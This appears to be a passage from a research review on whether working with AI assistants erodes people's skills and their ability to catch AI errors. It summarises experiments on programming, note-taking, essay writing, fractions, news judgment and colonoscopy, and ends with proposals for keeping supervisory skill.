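Neither argument explains these misses well. The code was a single function in full view, so no summary had hidden the defect. Participants also fixed more defects in the second half of the session than in the first (51% against 28%), whereas exhausted participants would have fixed fewer. Practice and feedback on their first three tasks may have helped. Many of them didn't know what could be wrong. An agent could give them an idea by reporting that it had never tested refunds. Dissanayake and colleagues propose that tools point out untested requirements in this way, but they haven't yet tried it.

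Seeing checks fail may sharpen people's attention only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task in which the checks had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure.

Participants who knew more about programming fixed more of the silent defects, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. If catching an agent's errors depends on being able to do the work oneself, people who lose that ability by delegating will also become worse at checking.

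## What happens to users' skills over time

Programmers who knew more caught more of a coding agent's hidden errors, so it matters whether people keep and build their knowledge while they use AI. After a trainee heating adviser has worked with an assistant for a year, her manager could test her skills by asking her to write a recommendation with the assistant, write one without it, or review one in which the assistant has made a mistake.

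Working with AI, working without it, and judging its output test different abilities. A worker's performance with AI could improve just because the company switched to a better model. Her performance without AI shows what she has learned or kept, and deskilling would lower it. Her skill at judging AI output determines how many of the assistant's mistakes reach clients. A year of AI use could improve one of these abilities and weaken another.

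Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that companies' usage records mostly show people's tasks and output with AI, not whether people become better at doing those tasks alone. Controlled experiments can test this directly, but only in narrow groups and settings. Fan concludes that existing measurements can't show whether AI erodes skill formation across a population.

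### When leftover work is good practice

If practice builds skill, an assistant that leaves synthesis to its users might sometimes help them. A trainee who compares three heating systems herself for each house may, after ten houses, see at once which facts matter, which makes her better at the next similar task. But some of the effort is extraneous load, such as converting figures to the same units, and teaches her almost nothing about heating.

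A homeowner who won't choose another heating system for fifteen years gains less from making the same comparison. Even the trainee benefits only if she can do the missing step and finds out whether she got it right. A good teacher would choose which step to leave out and check her answer, but an assistant that happens to omit the comparison does neither, so she could keep practising the same mistake.

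Education researchers use the term "assistance dilemma" for the problem of how much help to give learners. Learners need enough help to avoid getting stuck, but not so much that they don't practise.

### Varying how much of the synthesis AI does

In *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement* (2025), Chen, Ruan and colleagues tested three levels of AI help with 30 University of Michigan students who found note-taking difficult. Each student watched three lectures of about nine minutes, one at each level. The minimal version showed a live transcript. The intermediate version added a short summary about every 15 seconds, and the automated version produced structured notes every one or two minutes. In all three, students could drag the AI's text into their own notes and edit it.

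After each lecture, they answered five questions without their notes, then revised their answers with the notes in front of them.

| AI help | Average score without notes | Average score after revising with notes | Inserted AI passages that students edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal (transcript) | 11.9 | 13.3 | 26% |
| Intermediate (short summaries) | 13.9 | 15.3 | 40% |
| Automated (structured notes) | 10.3 | 12.1 | 8% |

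Students did best with the short summaries. On the test without notes, the gap between the intermediate and automated versions was 3.6 points, or a little more than one standard deviation, which is large for an education experiment. The automated version produced the longest notes, but students who used it still scored lowest on the test that let them consult their notes. They rarely edited these notes, and one admitted to "zoning out".

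Students had to do the most synthesis with the transcript, but they learned less from it than from the summaries. They also found it much harder to read, so some of their effort was probably unproductive. Their ratings of overall mental effort did not differ significantly between the three versions, which suggests that the summaries helped them learn without making the task feel harder. Students still liked the automated version best.

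The versions also differed in timing. Structured notes could arrive two minutes after the lecturer had moved on, and reading them may have distracted students from the lecture. So the experiment can't separate the effect of having the synthesis done for them from the effect of getting it late and in large blocks. Students took the tests minutes after each lecture, so the results don't show what they remembered a week later.

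*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments in which 10,462 participants learned about a topic from either AI summaries or ordinary web search, then wrote advice on it. Those who used AI summaries felt less invested in their advice, which was sparser and less original. Recipients were also less likely to adopt it. In some experiments, both groups received identical facts, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*, so better information alone can't explain the web users' advantage.

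Melumad and Yun's explanation is that people who search the web have to find and combine the sources themselves. This is the best support for the idea that synthesis left to the user can be good practice. Adding live web links to the AI summaries did not remove the disadvantage, perhaps because people had little reason to open the sources once they had a summary. But the quality of someone's advice depends on both effort and knowledge, so a person who feels less invested may write little about a subject they understand well. In an article for PsyPost, one of the researchers says an assistant is fine for quick factual answers that don't require deep knowledge.

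### Thinking before the AI writes

An assistant can also let people do some of the thinking first and help with the rest later. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) asked 398 people to write a short essay on the four-day working week using four source summaries. One group had no AI, and another had an ordinary chatbot that would write text on request. A third group started with a tutor-like assistant and got the ordinary chatbot only once their draft contained a position and a supporting argument. The researchers call this "Engage-to-Unlock". A fourth group started with the same tutor, but each person got the chatbot after the same wait as someone in the third group, regardless of what they had written.

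Then, without AI help, everyone judged eight AI-written passages about the same sources. Four of the passages misreported the evidence or drew a conclusion it didn't support.

People who had to think first spent 28.0 minutes writing, compared with 23.3 for those with the ordinary chatbot. They then judged the passages faster, in 17.4 minutes against 22.2 (about half a standard deviation), so the total time was almost the same. They reported more effort while writing (5.15 against 4.47 on a seven-point scale). About 27% of their final text came word for word from the AI, compared with 47% in the ordinary chatbot group.

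The groups did not differ significantly in how accurately they judged the passages, with averages between 62% and 66%. They caught only about half of the flawed ones. When people in the Engage-to-Unlock group caught a flaw, they named its type correctly 90% of the time, compared with 78% in the ordinary chatbot group. But out of all the flawed passages, the Engage-to-Unlock group caught and correctly classified 44% and the chatbot group 38%, a gap that could be due to chance.

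Su and colleagues suggest that thinking early helped people understand the subject, which made later checking faster. This explanation is less convincing because the group without AI did all the thinking themselves but took 21.0 minutes to judge the passages, longer than the Engage-to-Unlock group. The tutor's questions may have helped, or people who had written everything themselves may have been more tired.

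The researchers compared the Engage-to-Unlock group with the fourth group to test whether thinking matters more than waiting. The Engage-to-Unlock group finished checking 2.9 minutes faster, but the fourth group was recruited separately, and a timer fault kept 14 of its 94 members from getting their scheduled access. The experiment is fairly good evidence that design can move effort to an earlier stage without adding to the total. It doesn't show that people acquire a lasting skill, because both tasks were in the same session.

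### Learning a programming library

To measure what people have learned from working with AI, researchers have to test them without it. Shen and Tamkin (2026) did this in a randomised trial at Anthropic, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio, and half could use a GPT-4o assistant capable of writing the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors in it.

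The AI group averaged 4.15 points lower out of 27, a fairly large gap of 0.74 standard deviations. (The paper reports the gap as 17%, although 4.15 is about 15% of 27.) The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing prompts. But everyone in the AI group finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone. This slowed them down, but it probably taught them how Trio fails.

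Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six styles of use.

| Style | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked AI to fix or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
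| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who repeatedly asked AI to fix their code took the longest and learned the least. They focused on getting the program to run and left understanding it to the assistant. The two people who scored 86% also had AI write their code, but then questioned it until they understood the result. An assistant can therefore do the whole task without preventing learning, provided the user then studies what it did.

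But the groups are tiny, and people chose their own style. Someone eager to learn Trio would probably ask for more explanations and remember more of them. Researchers would have to assign styles at random to show that the style itself makes the difference.

### Ten minutes with an answer machine

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total. Participants practised fractions or reading comprehension, with or without GPT-5 in a sidebar. In the fraction experiments, the researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions in advance, so typing "answer?" was enough to get one. After about ten minutes, the researchers removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. Participants could skip a problem, and neither skipping nor a wrong answer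 affected their pay.

| Experiment | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever having AI | Difference in standard deviations | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 0.45 | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 0.20 | 10%* | 7%* |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 0.42 | 8% | 1% |

*\*This difference could be due to chance.*

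The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, but people with AI could reach three by copying the AI's answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so the group without AI lost many of its weakest members. In the improved design, the researchers decided whom to exclude using a short test that everyone took before the AI appeared. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

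People in the improved experiment also reported how they had used the assistant. The 61% who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints or clarification. But people who had access to AI but chose not to use it solved 89%, compared with 77% in the group that never had access. Neither of these groups had any help, so the most likely explanation is that the people who declined it were more able or more motivated. The same may be true of those who asked for hints.

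The skipped problems suggest that AI affects people's willingness to try as well as their ability. Liu and colleagues propose that after a few instant answers, ordinary work starts to feel unreasonably slow. They also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. A simpler explanation may be that people were annoyed at losing a useful tool halfway through a task, and that annoyance might pass in an hour. The experiments can't rule this out, because the final problems came immediately after people lost the tool.

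### A month of checking the news

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people for four weeks. At the start, after two weeks and after four, the participants judged whether news pictures and headlines were real or fake. In each session, they judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, and then judged new items alone. While they had the chatbot, their accuracy was about 21 percentage points higher than at the start of the session.

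Users' accuracy in telling real news from fake immediately after using the chatbot fell by 15.3 points between the first session and the last. The whole decline came from users mistaking more fake items for real news, while they remained about as good at recognising real items.

Accuracy at the start of each session, before people used the chatbot, is a better test of lasting skill. It fell by only 6.8 points over the month, with a plausible range from a 15.3-point fall to a 1.7-point rise. Both scores behind the larger decline came from tests taken just after a chatbot discussion, although MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes that decline as a comparison with people's ability before the study started. People may have been tired after the discussion, or still in the habit of waiting for the chatbot's view. Rani and colleagues conclude that they partly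 recovered between sessions.

The study had no group that judged the news without AI for a month, so boredom or harder items in the last session could explain some of the decline. The clearer finding is that people did not improve despite three sessions with a chatbot that explained how to tell real news from fake, although about a quarter of them came to believe it was teaching them.

The chatbot's guiding questions correlated with slightly lower accuracy on fake items during the discussion and higher accuracy afterwards. In the MIT News article, Danry describes this as a trade-off between speed and effort. The evidence for it is weak, because the correlation with later accuracy was modest (0.29) and was one of many the researchers tested. Asking people how confident they were correlated with lower accuracy afterwards (-0.42), so pausing alone doesn't explain why guiding questions would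 help.

### Evidence from ordinary use

The best-known evidence that experienced professionals lose skill comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Some clinics use AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen. In a 2025 paper, Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after.

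According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before their centres began using AI and in 22.4% of 648 examinations afterwards. The plausible range for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

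These doctors already had the skill, and the outcome matters to patients. But nobody assigned doctors or patients at random. The patients examined without AI in the later period may have had fewer adenomas to find, and other changes at the centres could also have affected the result. The review treats the result as an early signal.

A smaller study suggests the opposite for trainees. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) looked back at the independent work of six doctors and reported better results from those who had trained with AI. Six people are too few to settle the question, but the result is plausible. A mark on the screen can show a beginner what to look for, while an expert may learn to wait for it. Unlike an assistant that writes a recommendation, this kind of AI points to something the doctor can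 examine directly.

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. The share who used AI daily rose from 52% to 96%. Participants solved 95% of the simplest mathematical problems, 81% and 67% of the intermediate ones, and 48% of the most complex.

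That decline is from easier to harder problems, so it isn't evidence that anyone's ability fell over the six months. People would normally do worse on harder problems, with or without AI. The pilot had no comparison group, its surveys didn't all include the same people, and the researchers ran no statistical tests of the differences. Its more useful finding is that on the most complex problem, people's confidence in their answers exceeded their accuracy by 35 percentage points.

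### Do lower scores mean lost skills?

A low score without AI can mean that someone has lost a skill or that they never learned it. To estimate the effect of AI, researchers need tests at two points in time and a comparison group:

effect of AI = change in unaided score with AI use − change in unaided score without AI use

Suppose the trainee adviser's score rises from 20 to 50 out of 100 after a year with an assistant, while similar trainees without one rise from 20 to 65. The assistant's effect is 30 − 45 = −15 points. An experienced colleague falls from 80 to 70 with the assistant, while similar advisers without one fall from 80 to 79. The effect is −10 − (−1) = −9 points. The effect is worse for the trainee, but only her colleague is deskilled, because the trainee still gains 30 points.

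The colleague may need only occasional practice to recover what he knew, but the trainee has to be taught it. If a company's trainees stop improving at 50, it will eventually have no experts at 80 to review the assistant's work.

By this standard, none of the studies firmly establishes deskilling. Shen and Tamkin's programmers had never used Trio, so they missed a chance to learn it. Liu and colleagues' participants already knew how to work with fractions and are very unlikely to have forgotten in ten minutes, though they missed some practice and may have lost some patience. Rani and colleagues tested the same people repeatedly but had no comparison group. The colonoscopy study comes closest because it measured experienced people before and after, but it also had no comparison group.

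AI can also help people learn. *The calculator analogy*, a paper on the lessons of earlier classroom technology for language models, describes four large meta-analyses from 2025 that found mostly positive effects on achievement and knowledge. It notes that the technology is too new for studies of long-term effects. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* combined 12 randomised trials of personalised learning aids built on language models. Students who used them scored about half a standard deviation higher on knowledge tests. But results varied so much across the trials that the effect in a new setting could plausibly range from a clear loss to a very large gain, and the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low.

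These results don't contradict the experiments on programming and fractions. A learning aid is meant to teach, while Shen and Tamkin told their participants to finish as fast as possible. Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students who practised maths with GPT-4 later did worse without it, though a version designed as a tutor reduced this harm. Su and colleagues cite experiments by Lira and colleagues in which AI help with writing improved people's later work without AI, because it gave them good examples to learn from.

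### Skills people may no longer need

Losing a skill does little harm if nobody needs it again. Few people regret being unable to calculate a square root by hand. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz partly because an assistant can easily correct a forgotten comma. They expect remembering such details to matter less as AI tools spread.

A fading skill still matters if the tool may be unavailable, if other skills build on it, or if people use it to check the tool. Liu and colleagues use fractions as an example of a skill that others build on. A calculator can add fractions, but a child who doesn't understand them will struggle with algebra. The colonoscopy result matters because doctors use their skill to check the AI. If the AI overlooks a growth, the patient depends on the doctor to notice it.

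The trainee adviser may never again need to calculate a house's heat loss by hand, but she needs to know roughly what the figure should be, or she won't notice when the assistant is wrong by a factor of ten. She can probably stop practising the long calculation if she keeps making rough estimates.

### Whether people can supervise work they no longer do

Many people expect to move from doing tasks to supervising AI that does them. In its summary of the programming trial, Anthropic says people will still need the skills to catch errors and oversee AI where mistakes have serious consequences. But people may acquire those skills mainly by doing the work themselves. To notice a mistake, a person needs some idea of what the right answer looks like. Without practice, that idea may become vague, and a fluent wrong answer will seem as good as a correct one.

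But supervising a task sometimes requires different knowledge from doing it. A manager who can't program can still see that an invoice total is wrong. Good design can also reduce what a supervisor needs to know. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, interactive layouts helped students find faulty steps in school maths. The argument that supervision depends on practice is strongest for errors that no simple test reveals, such as a refund that a program skips without warning.

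The programming trial gives this argument its best experimental support. Shen and Tamkin chose questions on finding errors and reading code because these skills matter for supervising AI, and the AI group fell furthest behind the others on finding errors. Anthropic sells coding assistants, so it had no commercial reason to hope for this result. But the quiz covered a library that was new to the programmers. The trial shows that people who let AI do unfamiliar work may not learn to supervise that work. It did not test whether experienced supervisors lose their skill.

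The link that Dissanayake and colleagues found between programming knowledge and fixing silent defects fits too, but they compared different people. A programmer who learned to program ten years ago and now delegates everything might still recognise a suspicious line.

Su and colleagues tested most directly how well people judge AI output, and their results are more reassuring. People who wrote with an ordinary chatbot were not significantly worse at judging AI passages than people who first thought for themselves. But one essay involves very little delegation, and a supervisor's skill could take years to fade.

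People might also keep the skill by practising supervision. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study improved within a single session, possibly because they got feedback on their early tasks. A company could give similar feedback by planting errors in AI output and telling reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. This would also measure the share of errors they catch, which ordinary work doesn't reveal.

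Another option is to keep doing a small share of the work unaided. If an assistant saves the adviser 28 minutes per house, doing one house in ten without it reduces her saving over ten houses from 280 minutes to 252. In return, she gets regular practice, and her manager can see whether her unaided work is getting worse. Nobody knows whether one in ten is enough. That probably depends on how quickly the skill fades and how often the assistant is wrong.

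Fan proposes studying such questions in ordinary use. With users' consent, researchers would link records of their AI use to independent tests of their ability, and vary whether the assistant gives answers, hints, feedback or an evaluation of the user's own attempt. If the tests included AI output with planted errors, researchers could track each person's ability to do a task separately from their ability to judge the AI's work. If people who delegated a task for a year got worse at it but still caught as many errors as those who kept doing it, they would have kept their ability to supervise the AI.
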